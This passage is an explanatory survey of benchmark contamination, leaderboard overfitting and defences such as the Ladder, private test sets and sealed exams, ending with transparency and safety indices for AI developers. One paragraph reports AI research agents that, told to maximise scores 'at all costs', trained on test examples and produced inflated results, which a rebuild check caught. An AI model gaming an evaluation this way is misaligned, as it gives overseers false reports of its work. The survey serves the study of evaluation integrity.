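The choice of training data can affect a model's test score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained copies of one small maths model on 1,000 examples from different collections. The copies' accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16% depending on the collection.

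Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one example with a known answer. The model first trains on that example to learn the format. It then answers each of the benchmark's questions many times and is rewarded whenever an answer matches its most common answer to that question. Changing the starting example altered the result by less than 1%. To check that models weren't just fitting to particular questions, Wang and Heckel trained them on half of the test and scored them on the other half. Accuracy was almost the same on both halves.

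They gave the same preparation to a 7-billion-parameter maths model and to several versions that other teams had trained further to improve its reasoning. In published results, those versions beat the original by 27 points on average. After equal preparation, the gap almost vanished. However, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the output of a much stronger model, kept a consistent lead, which suggests that equal preparation doesn't erase every real improvement.

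The 27 points may overstate the original gap, since the published scores came from different papers and the test conditions may have differed. The preparation is also a form of reinforcement learning, and several of the improved versions had already undergone reinforcement learning. As with GSM8K, the experiment shows what the original model can quickly learn.

### How outsiders look for contamination

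The most direct way to find contamination is to search the training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Such a check finds copies and can find paraphrases, but it would not catch a new exercise of the same kind as a test item.

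Outsiders can rarely check how far a model's training data overlap with tests. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that most models have no public figures on this overlap, and that nobody but the developer can measure it without the training data.

Outsiders therefore look for signs in a model's behaviour. Some methods check whether the model assigns unusually high probability to text connected with a test question. Others compare those probabilities with another model's, change the wording to see how the model reacts, or look for suspiciously similar answers across attempts. Researchers grade these methods by how often a question the model has seen gets a higher suspicion score than one it hasn't. Guessing would achieve 50%, and a perfect method 100%.

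Wang, Li and colleagues tested ten methods for detecting contamination on models that write out their reasoning before answering (*On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, 2025). They trained each model on half the questions from six benchmarks and kept the other half for comparison. The training raised one model's average score by about 9 points. Several detection methods then achieved around 73%, and one that assumes access to the distribution of the training data achieved 89%.

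After a round of ordinary reinforcement learning, the signs of contamination faded, but the contaminated model still scored about five points higher than an uncontaminated one. When Wang and colleagues instead contaminated a strong reasoning model at the very end of its training, almost all the detection methods did little better than guessing. The model had also become more confident on similar questions it had never seen, so there was little difference to detect between those and the questions it had trained on.

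The reinforcement-learning experiments used small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and only a short period of extra training. Wang and colleagues expect longer training to hide the signs of contamination completely, but this is an extrapolation. Even so, a model that passes one of these checks may well be contaminated.

Weak signs that a model was trained on individual questions can still add up over a whole test. With 250 seen and 250 unseen questions, random guesses about which were seen would usually be right between 45% and 55% of the time, so even 60% accuracy would be strong evidence. But it is hard to find unseen questions that are otherwise similar.

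A continually run evaluation can test a model on questions written after its release, which it can't have trained on. If the model does much better on old questions than on new ones of equal difficulty, the likely reason is that it trained on the old ones. This comparison can't detect training on tasks like the test, because that raises scores on both old and new questions.

### When contamination pays

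Godey and colleagues had to decide whether to remove test questions from their own training data. They chose not to, because they would be comparing their models with others whose developers had not done so thoroughly. They then described the incentives as a game. Each developer i chooses a contamination level cᵢ between 0 and 1 and receives

uᵢ = m(cᵢ − c̄) − αcᵢ − βp(cᵢ) − γ

Here c̄ is the other developers' average level, and m is the value of the higher score that contamination brings. α is the loss in the model's general quality per unit of contamination. The function p is the chance of detection, which rises from 0 to 1, and β is the penalty for being caught. γ is a fixed loss that applies only if the developer contaminates at all.

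A developer can't change c̄, so its best choice doesn't depend on what the others do. If m is no larger than α, the only equilibrium is for nobody to contaminate. If m is larger, and the risk of detection rises at an increasing rate, the best positive level of contamination is where the benefit of a little more, m − α, equals the extra expected penalty, βp′(c). The developer chooses that level if the net gain, (m − α)c − βp(c), is larger than γ. All developers are alike, so they all make the same choice.

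In an invented example, m = 10, α = 4, β = 10, γ = 0.5 and p(c) = c². The best positive level of contamination is 0.3, where the net gain of 0.9 exceeds the fixed cost of 0.5. Every developer therefore contaminates at 0.3, and none gains a lead. Each loses 2.6 in total, made up of 1.2 in quality, 0.9 in expected penalties and 0.5 in fixed costs. They would all be better off if none contaminated, but then any one of them could gain 0.4 by contaminating alone.

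If the penalty doubles to 20, the net gain falls to 0.45 and nobody contaminates. If detection becomes half as likely at every level of contamination, the level developers choose doubles to 0.6. Wang and colleagues' findings suggest that detection is less likely than developers might have feared, which in this game would lead them to contaminate more.

Godey and colleagues think the real field is probably closer to shared contamination. They believe that developers gain more from a lead on well-known benchmarks than from better writing, and that mild contamination is hard to prove. They haven't measured m, α or β, so this is a judgement.

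The game also assumes that scores rise steadily with contamination, but in the paper's own experiment the gains levelled off. Its reward depends on the size of a developer's lead, and a prize for first place could instead produce the unstable races that Chen and colleagues describe. The fixed cost makes little sense for accidental contamination, because developers do extra work only if they remove the leaked questions.

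### How many datasets a developer would have to train on

Many benchmarks combine dozens of datasets, and a developer may be able to reach first place by training on only some of them. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, by Gordienko, Schollmeyer, Kreuter and Jansen, treats such a benchmark as an election in which each dataset is a voter that ranks the models. Training a model on a dataset is like bribing that voter to rank the model higher.

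The paper proves that finding the cheapest set of datasets to train on is NP-hard if the leaderboard ranks models by their average win rate across datasets, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, because standard software found exact answers for the two real benchmarks in the paper, and a developer doesn't need the cheapest set.

They also calculated the smallest number of datasets that would put each model first. If the leaderboard uses average scores, the developer starts with the datasets where its model has the most room to improve, and stops when

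G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₖ ≥ mΔ

Each G is the possible gain on one dataset, m is now the number of datasets, and Δ is the gap to the leader's average. With ten datasets and a gap of six points, the developer needs to gain 60 points in total. If its model scores 40 on one dataset, raising that score to 100 closes the gap. Under average win rate, the same improvement could at most move the model from last to first on one of the ten datasets.

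The table gives the number for the median model. Under pairwise majority, a model comes first if, compared with each rival in turn, it scores at least as well on at least half of the datasets.

| Way of combining datasets | MMLU: 57 subjects, 22 models | BIG-Bench Hard: 24 tasks, 4,507 models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
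| Average win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Average win rate is the hardest to rig by this measure, but the median model is usually far from first place. Developers of models near the top have more reason to cheat and need a smaller gain to come first. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could come first by cheating on five or fewer subjects under average scores, compared with one under average win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, about 1% of models could come first by cheating on five tasks under average scores, compared with 0.5% under average win rate and 0.3% under pairwise majority. Average win rate therefore has no clear advantage over pairwise majority when the cheating model is already near the top.

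The calculations assume that a model gets a perfect score on every dataset it trains on and the same score as before on all the others. Godey and colleagues' contaminated models fell short of perfect scores, which would increase the number of datasets needed, but they also improved on some other tests, which would reduce it.

The number of datasets also matters less if training on more of them takes almost no extra effort. Anyone can download all 57 MMLU subjects together, so a developer willing to train on 16 could easily train on the rest. A rule that requires more datasets is an obstacle only if each one adds to the effort or the risk of detection, or if some are secret. Like the Borda count, average win rate makes a model's rank depend on which other models take part. Partly for this reason, HELM, the project that supplied the MMLU results, used average scores for a new leaderboard in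 2025.

### A search for inflated scores

If developers train heavily for the tests they advertise, their models should look stronger on those tests than on others. Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind checked this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They fitted a formula much like those used in item response theory, but with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. This puts models and benchmarks on one scale, even if no model has taken every test.

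To check for gaming, Ho and colleagues used benchmarks from 2024 or later. Nine were publicised, meaning at least one of eight leading developers had reported a score on each, and ten were not. They estimated each model's capability twice, once from each group. On average, the estimates from the publicised benchmarks were 0.12 units higher.

The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so this difference equals two to three months of progress. To see whether chance could explain it, Ho and colleagues split the benchmarks at random many times. Differences this large were common, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37 and an average of 0.22. They found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimised for publicised tests or reported them selectively.

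With only 19 benchmarks, the check could easily have missed a moderate effect. If the random differences roughly follow a normal curve, an average p-value of 0.22 implies a standard error of about 0.10 to 0.16 units. A gap would then have to be at least 0.27 to 0.39 units, or six to eight months of progress, for the check to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The result is evidence against very large inflation across the field, but it is compatible with inflation equal to several months of progress.

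The way Ho and colleagues grouped the tests may also hide an effect. They count a benchmark as publicised if even one developer has reported it, although the others may have ignored it. Developers may also train for tests they never report. Both would make the two groups look more alike.

The data also leave out systems built specifically for one benchmark, such as the many agents designed for SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. This makes sense for estimating general capability, but it excludes some of the most likely cases of gaming.

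Averaging over all developers could also hide differences between them. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether models can tell where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the two companies specialise in different abilities, which need not be gaming.

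The result doesn't contradict the advantages of 7 and 19 points that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found. Practice with multiple choice or maths problems helps on every test of that kind, publicised or not, so comparing publicised tests with others would miss much of the gain. Wang and Heckel's 2026 experiment is more informative about such practice because it gives the original model and its improved versions the same preparation. However, it covers small open maths models, and the leading companies don't release the weights needed to repeat it on their best models.

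## Hidden questions, limited feedback and sealed exams

A developer can't train on test questions it has never seen, so many organisers keep theirs secret. But a developer learns a little about the hidden answers each time it submits a model and gets back a score. If it keeps adjusting the model to raise that score, the model can overfit, meaning that it does much better on the hidden questions than on new ones of the same kind.

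### How a score gives answers away

Suppose a hidden test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and a contestant answers "yes" to all of them and scores 47. The contestant then changes the first answer to "no" and resubmits. If the score rises to 48, "no" is correct, and if it falls to 46, "yes" is. By repeating this for each question, the contestant can work out the answer key in about 100 submissions without reading the questions.

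*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that also works with less exact scores. The contestant might submit 200 random sheets, keep those that score above 50, and then answer each question the way most of the kept sheets do. About 92 sheets will qualify, with an average score of 54%. Because the kept sheets all lean slightly towards the right answers, their majority vote is right on about 80% of the questions, though it would be right on only half of any new ones.

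Best-of-N selection from the same 200 sheets would score only about 64, because it benefits from the lucky guesses on one sheet, while the attack combines lucky guesses from many. With k submissions and n hidden answers, the attack's gain is roughly proportional to √(k/n), so quadrupling the submissions roughly doubles it.

A developer that submits a language model usually can't set each answer separately, which makes such attacks harder. But a milder version happens in ordinary hill climbing, because some of the changes a team keeps raised the hidden score only by luck.

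### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish a new score only when it clearly beats the developer's previous best. They describe the method with error rates, but it works the same way with accuracy. The organisers choose a step size η, such as 2 percentage points, and treat each submission as follows.

1. They calculate its accuracy on the hidden questions without showing it to anyone.
2. They compare this with the developer's published best. A first submission has nothing to beat.
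3. If the new accuracy is higher by more than η, they round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, they show the old best again.

Here is an invented run with a step of 2 points.

| Submission | Hidden accuracy | Accuracy it has to exceed | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.7% | none | 70% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 72% | 70% |
| 3 | 73.4% | 72% | 74% |
| 4 | 72.9% | 76% | 74% |
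| 5 | 76.9% | 76% | 76% |

The second submission scored 0.9 points higher than the first, and the fourth scored 0.5 points lower than the third, but the score shown to the developer stays the same both times. An ordinary leaderboard would have shown both differences, and the developer could have used them to choose its next change.

Each new best is at least η higher than the last, so with a step of 2 points there can be only about 50 of them, however many models the developer submits. This limits the number of different histories of feedback that a developer could receive. Blum and Hardt count those histories and show that the hidden score is unlikely to be far wrong for any model they could lead to. After t submissions, the probability that the published score is more than ε + η away from the true accuracy of the best model so far is at most

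exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) ln(4t/η) + 1)

where n is the number of hidden questions, and true accuracy means accuracy on an unlimited supply of new ones. A longer test lowers this probability, while a smaller step raises it by allowing more histories.

With a well-chosen step, the error after k submissions on a test of n questions is at most proportional to (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). On a test of 10,000 questions, increasing the number of submissions from 10 to 1,000 raises this limit by only about 12%, while the gain from the attack on an ordinary leaderboard rises tenfold. The number of questions matters more, since using about eight times as many questions halves the limit.

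The guarantee is loose because it covers every strategy a developer might try. With 10,000 questions, 1,000 submissions and a step of 5 points, the formula guarantees only that the published score is within about 16 points of the truth, with 95% probability. With a million questions and a step of 1.2 points, the margin falls to about 3.5 points. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) adds randomness to the method, so that with n questions the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3). Halving the error then takes about 5.7 times as many questions.

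Since a good step size is hard to choose in advance, Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets it automatically. The organisers compare the new submission with the previous best question by question. If s is the standard deviation of the differences across n questions, the new submission must score higher by more than s/√n. With 2,000 questions, this step is about 0.7 percentage points if exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of the questions, and about 0.2 points if that happens on 1% of them.

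They tested the automatic version against their own attack in a simulation with 12,000 hidden answers, of which 4,000 counted towards the public leaderboard. The attack's answers were no better than chance on the other 8,000, but an ordinary leaderboard gave them a heavily inflated score. The Ladder's score was only slightly inflated. They also reran a real competition with 1,785 valid submissions, and the Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten. That competition had seen little overfitting, so the rerun shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest ranking but can't show a benefit.

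Participants can get round the Ladder by opening several accounts, since each gets its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of hidden questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer that tests 27 private variants separately could cause the same problem if each variant had its own ladder. Organisers can prevent this by keeping one ladder per developer or, as Blum and Hardt more cautiously suggest, one for each place in the ranking.

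The Ladder also hides small, real improvements. A team that gains 1.5 points sees no change until later gains take it over the step. This makes the method unattractive for a public leaderboard whose readers want to know which of two close models is ahead, although such a leaderboard often can't show that anyway.

### The reusable holdout and one-bit feedback

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes another way to limit feedback. Its method, Thresholdout, assumes that the developer has a training set similar to the hidden set, or holdout. When the developer asks how accurate a model is, an algorithm compares the model's accuracy on the two sets. If the two results are close, the developer learns only that they are close. If they are far apart, which is a sign of overfitting, the developer gets an answer with random noise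 added.

Thresholdout builds on differential privacy, a technique that keeps any single record from having much influence on a published result, so a developer can learn very little about any one hidden example. The holdout can answer an enormous number of queries as long as the developer doesn't overfit too often. The number of overfitting queries it tolerates grows roughly with the square of its size. In a blog post from the same year, *The reusable holdout*, Hardt says the Ladder gives more accurate results for leaderboards. To use Thresholdout with language models, organisers would also have to publish a set of similar questions for the comparison.

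Developers may not need exact scores to make progress. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI research agents, based on Claude Opus, build models for eight tasks, including image classification and text prediction. After each attempt, some agents saw an exact score, while others learned only whether they had beaten their previous best. On all eight tasks, the agents without exact scores did at least as well on fresh data as those with them. Bertran and colleagues think this is because the agents mostly chose between quite different approaches, whose effects were large enough to detect without an exact score.

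Such limited feedback also allows tighter guarantees. With at most 50 attempts and 7 improvements, no more than about 14 million different sequences of feedback can lead to the seventh improvement on any given attempt. For the five classification tasks, Bertran and colleagues obtained 95% confidence intervals ranging from ±0.6 to ±2.5 points.

### How much overfitting happens in practice

Competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, make it possible to check whether contestants overfit to the scores they see. Kaggle randomly divides each hidden test set into two parts, shows contestants their scores on one part during the competition, and uses the other part once, for the final ranking. If contestants overfit, their public scores should be higher than their final ones.

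*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It found little or no overfitting overall. Overfitting was harder to rule out among the best submissions, but the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had an obvious fault. One competition used brain recordings from a few people and did not divide them at random, and others had only a few hundred test examples.

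The ImageNet replication described earlier supports the same conclusion. The drop of 11 to 14 points on new photographs could have come from chance, harder photographs or overfitting to the old ones. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) ruled out chance, which could explain only about one point with 10,000 photographs. Overfitting should have made later models drop more, because their designers had spent longer tuning against the old photographs, but later models dropped less. Each extra point on the old photographs went with 1.1 extra points on the new ones. In the same comparison for CIFAR-10, a set of smaller images, each extra point on the old images went with 1.7 on the new ones. When the researchers built a test set from only the easiest new photographs, the models nearly regained their old scores, so difficulty explains most of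 the drop.

These results surprised many researchers, according to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025). One explanation, from *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that competing models make similar mistakes. If two unrelated models are both 75% accurate, chance will typically separate their scores by about 0.6 points on 10,000 photographs. If they differ on only 5% of the photographs, chance will separate them by about 0.2 points, so luck has less effect on which model scores highest. Another explanation, from *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), is that overfitting is harder when a question has many possible answers. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who look only for clear improvements on their previous best are in effect following the Ladder without knowing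 it.

Tuning directly against the test seems to do limited damage too. Researchers often try many values for a model's settings, such as how fast it learns, and keep the values that score best. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalysed many such searches and found no harmful over-selection in about 60%.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 small models and chose the settings once with separate data and once with the test. Using the test inflated scores on all five datasets, but by less than scores varied with how the data happened to be split. The ranking barely changed when every model had this advantage, but it can change when only one developer has it. Fregonara and colleagues cite a model that reached the top ranks of several leaderboards for predicting drug properties after being deliberately tuned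 on the tests.

These findings apply only partly to today's language models. Contestants on Kaggle and ImageNet mostly used the same training data, while language-model developers collect their own, which may include test questions. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites a test using GSM1k, a new set of school maths problems written to match GSM8K. Models in the Phi and Mistral families were up to 13% less accurate on the new set. If the new problems were just harder, accuracy should have fallen about equally for all families of similar strength, so some of these models had probably learned the old problems.

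AI agents can also make far more attempts than a human team, and they may take shortcuts. Bertran and colleagues gave some agents the test examples and told them to maximise the score "at all costs". At 38 of the 102 points where the test score had improved, that score was more than 10% better than the score on fresh data, often because the agent had trained on the test examples. To catch this, the researchers asked a new agent to rebuild each model from a description of no more than 128 tokens, without the test examples. False improvements didn't survive the rebuild, so the check caught all 38 cases, though it also wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

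For an organiser with thousands of hidden questions, leaked questions are probably a bigger risk than published scores. The main exception is a close race, where even a one-point gain from overfitting can decide first place.

### Degrees of secrecy

Kaggle usually gives contestants the test questions and hides only the answers. This worked well when a model had to learn from the training set, but a language-model developer could pay experts to answer the questions and then train on their answers.

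Other organisers, including those of ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam, publish one set of questions and hide a second set of the same kind. Developers can use the public set to check that their software works, and outsiders can see what the test involves. Comparing a model's scores on the two sets can reveal contamination. But developers can also use the public set for practice.

A fully private test gives developers less to practise on. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) use this approach in *M-GATE* to test grammar and translation in 30 languages. They publish a regularly updated leaderboard and a few example questions that don't count towards it. Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards also use unpublished questions, in areas such as coding and mathematics.

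| Arrangement | Example | What developers can study beforehand | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public questions, hidden answers | Kaggle's public leaderboard | All the questions | The questions, but not the answer key |
| Public and private sets | ARC-AGI | Half-public material and the type of task | The public set |
| Fully private set | M-GATE | A description and a few examples | The description and the scores |
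| Private set used once | Kaggle's final ranking | Similar questions, if the organisers publish any | Everything, if the organisers release it afterwards |

Secrecy also makes a benchmark's mistakes harder to find. Cruz and Aji describe how researchers corrected faulty questions in GSM8K, which is public. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had made the same number of errors on the original version, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected one. If GSM8K had been private, only its organisers could have discovered this.

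In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues argue for keeping a test's content private and its design public, to keep the benefits of both private and public benchmarks. The content is the questions, the answers and the scoring rules. The design is what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. Their main example is the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

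Counting the scoring rule as content is the most questionable part of this proposal. Truong and colleagues point out that developers can optimise for a known rule, as they can on Arena. They cite economic research in which an organiser announces that it will choose at random between two sets of weights. A risk-averse developer then spreads its effort over everything that might count. But if the rule stays secret afterwards, outsiders can't recalculate the ranking or notice a bad weight. An organiser could avoid this by publishing the possible rules in advance and revealing the chosen one with the results.

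### The leak through the developer's own servers

Most leading models run only on their developers' servers, so an organiser has to send every hidden question to the company it is testing. Truong and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, where candidates remember only some of the questions, while a server can store an exact copy of them all. The developer doesn't get the answer key, but it can have experts or a stronger model answer the stored questions. It may also train on them by accident if it reuses stored requests as training material.

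Organisers can slow the leak of hidden questions by sending only part of a large question bank in each test. If a bank has 2,000 questions and each test uses a random 200, a developer that stores every question will have seen 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of the bank after 10 tests and about 94% after 27. Private trials of many variants can therefore quickly expose most of the bank, even if the organisers never publish the scores.

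A developer can promise by contract not to train on the questions, or not to store them at all. Burkert and colleagues list such training-exclusion guarantees among the proposed defences. A guarantee gives an honest company a reason to filter the questions out of its data, but outsiders can rarely check that it has. SEAL's organisers go further and exclude models whose developers may already have seen the questions through earlier tests.

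Encrypting stored or published test files keeps them out of web collections. But encryption alone doesn't stop a developer from recording the questions, because the server has to decrypt them before an ordinary model can read them.

The more secure solution is for organisers to run the model themselves, so that the questions stay with them. The US standards agency NIST tests face recognition this way, running companies' software on images it never gives out. Organisers can do the same with any open-weight model. Companies with closed models would have to let the weights, their most valuable files, leave their own computers, or agree to use a machine that neither side fully controls.

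If that isn't possible, organisers can look for signs of a leak. They could send a developer 500 questions to test one model and hold back another 500 of the same difficulty, then test the developer's next model on both sets. If that model scores about 60%, a score more than six points higher on the old questions than on the new ones would be hard to explain by chance. A smaller leak would go unnoticed, and the second set is no longer secret after the comparison.

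### A sealed exam for language models

Cruz and Aji propose avoiding reuse altogether. In their "LLM Olympiad", named after school science competitions, developers commit to a final version of their model before they see any tasks. Even the types of task are secret. The organisers publish a syllabus that covers only practical rules, such as the format of questions and answers, the time limit and how they will combine the scores.

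The exam would run in this order.

1. Over four to six weeks, anyone may propose tasks. To prevent leaks, people who write tasks normally can't enter a model.
2. A small committee spends about four weeks choosing the tasks, checking them for copies of existing material and looking for loopholes. It then locks the questions and marking code in an encrypted file and publishes the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents.
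3. Developers have another four to six weeks to enter, followed by a deadline after which they may not change their models.
4. The organisers run every model with the same software over one or two weeks. If they find a marking error, they have to announce it, correct it and rerun all the entries.
5. They publish the results, and within another two to four weeks they release the tasks, answers and code so that others can repeat the exam.

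A sealed exam gives developers no feedback that they could use to tune their entries. They can still try many variants privately, but they can't pick the one that happened to score highest on the exam. Since all the models run under the same conditions, no developer can raise its score by choosing favourable instructions or settings. Once the questions are released, anyone can check them, which a permanently private test doesn't allow.

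The seal isn't perfect, because the tasks exist before the models are final. Someone who proposes a task on the first day could know about it for up to 16 weeks before the deadline. Organisers could prevent this by collecting tasks only after the deadline, but the models would then be months old when the exam took place.

Closed models, which include many of the models people most want to compare, are a larger problem. Their developers would provide access to a server and promise not to change the model, but the organisers couldn't see what the server was doing. A company might alter the model or send questions to a different one, sometimes unintentionally. Cruz and Aji suggest repeating a few questions to detect changes, and listing closed models separately with a warning that their results are less certain.

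A small exam also gives an imprecise ranking. Cruz and Aji suggest starting with 5 to 10 tasks of 100 to 500 questions each. Suppose an exam has eight tasks, and the gap between two models' scores varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average gap then has a standard error of 10/√8, or about 3.5 points, so a lead of less than about seven points could easily come from the choice of tasks. Adding more questions to each task would hardly help. The organisers would need more tasks, which are the hardest thing to get because their writers have to keep them secret and usually give up the chance to compete.

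Sealed exams would also be infrequent. The schedule takes 15 to 22 weeks from the first call for tasks to the full release, and Cruz and Aji imagine perhaps one exam a year. The 11 developers that Baack and colleagues studied announced 139 models in 2025, an average of more than one a month each. Most new models would never be entered in the exam, and many that were would have a successor before the next one. Customers choosing a model between exams would still need a continually updated leaderboard.

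Cruz and Aji have not yet run such an exam, and they present it as an addition to existing tests. Its best use may be to check the leaderboards that people consult every week. Organisers could save a leaderboard's ranking on the day of the deadline and compare it with the exam results. If one developer's models fell much further than rival models on the sealed tasks, its leaderboard scores would deserve a closer look. With only eight tasks, however, the exam would reveal only large falls.

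## Public evaluations of safety, honesty and openness

Customers notice when a model writes bad code, so a developer would have reason to improve its coding even without a leaderboard. But they may never find out that an agent cheated on a task they didn't check, or that its developer stopped publishing where its training data comes from. Public scores would be especially useful if they improved this kind of conduct, which customers don't directly pay for. The clearest evidence that public scores can do this comes from face-analysis software, an older technology.

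### Naming companies in face-analysis audits

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of software that predicts a person's gender from a photograph. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made very few mistakes with lighter-skinned men and many with darker-skinned women.

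*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three products on the same photographs and also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not covered.

| Company | Named in 2018? | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Same group, second audit | Error for everyone, second audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
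| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and Raji and Buolamwini found that the companies' error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The test has about 270 photographs of darker-skinned women, so an error rate of 30% has a standard error of about 3 points, and chance can't explain the improvement.

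Showing that public naming caused the improvement is harder. The timing fits, error rates fell most for the demographic group the audit had highlighted, and Amazon's product was still about as bad as IBM's and Face++'s had been in the first audit. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in that audit. They might have improved just as much from an even worse start, in which case progress across the industry could explain the results. The named companies also weren't chosen at random. A stronger experiment would have tested all five companies first, then publicised the results of three chosen at random.

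Because the audits used the same photographs twice and the companies knew what kind of test had embarrassed them, it is unclear how far the improvement carried over to other faces. Customers also had some reason to care about the fault, since fixing it made the product more accurate. The audits are therefore good evidence that publicity can make companies correct a fault they had neglected, but weaker evidence that it can make them give up something profitable.

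Audits can also influence companies through lawmakers. Buolamwini (2019) cited both audits in testimony to the US Congress. But Raji and Buolamwini (2023) wrote in *Actionable Auditing Revisited* that researchers still struggle to understand the real-world effects of such audits.

### Three editions of a transparency index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI developers on openness since 2023, using 100 yes-or-no criteria. One criterion is whether a developer reveals how much energy it used to train its main model. The scoring is partly meant to encourage developers to share more information, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023).

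| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Criteria | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Original 100 | Researchers searched public material |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Original 100 | Companies sent in reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | New 100 | Reports from most companies, searches for six |

The average score rose by 21 points between the first two editions. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) attributes 7.6 of these to criteria about the resources used to build a model, 6.1 to criteria about the model itself, and 7.2 to criteria about its distribution and use. The criteria hadn't changed, but companies could now supply information that the researchers had been unable to find. Each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 criteria. Some of these points were easy to earn. Several companies,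 for example, clarified that they didn't use human labour to create training data.

The companies changed their conduct by publishing more, which is what an openness index measures, and outsiders learned new facts. This doesn't mean the companies changed anything else, since a developer gets the same point for disclosing high carbon emissions as for disclosing low ones.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the drop in the average score from 58 to 41 as a reversal of earlier progress. But the 2025 index also replaced the criteria, adding more about how companies acquire data and monitor their models after release. It scored some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which got only 14 points. The average is also sensitive to single companies. Without IBM, which scored 95, it would have been about 36.

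New companies can't explain the whole drop, because six companies that appeared in both editions lost an average of 15.5 points. Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost between 2 and 6. The smaller losses could easily come from the new criteria. Rescoring both years on only the criteria they share would help settle this, just as shared questions help link two versions of LiveBench.

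The strongest evidence that a company has actually become less open is that it stops publishing something it used to publish. AI21 Labs disclosed the computation, energy and emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. It still had one of the three highest scores, so a company can stop disclosing important information and keep a good rank.

Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored in the middle of the 2025 table. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. If they are right, an index like this can embarrass the worst companies but gives the others little reason to improve. On Arena, by contrast, much of the publicity goes to whoever comes first. The index's top three companies sell mainly to businesses. Perhaps business customers ask for this kind of information, in which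 case some openness is commercially useful.

One new criterion in 2025 was whether developers measure and disclose the overlap between their training data and the tests they report. No company did so adequately. One edition isn't enough to tell whether the criterion will change this, but Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve many of the areas where companies disclose least, and they suggest considering legislation. The first edition of the index already informed the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act. If companies later disclose more because the law requires it, comparing scores from before and after won't show how much the public ranking achieved by itself.

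### Grades for safety practices

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts reads evidence on each company's risk assessments, safety plans, governance and other practices, then gives grades from A to F. The evidence includes public documents and a questionnaire that companies can choose whether to answer. These were the overall grades in the first three editions:

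| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
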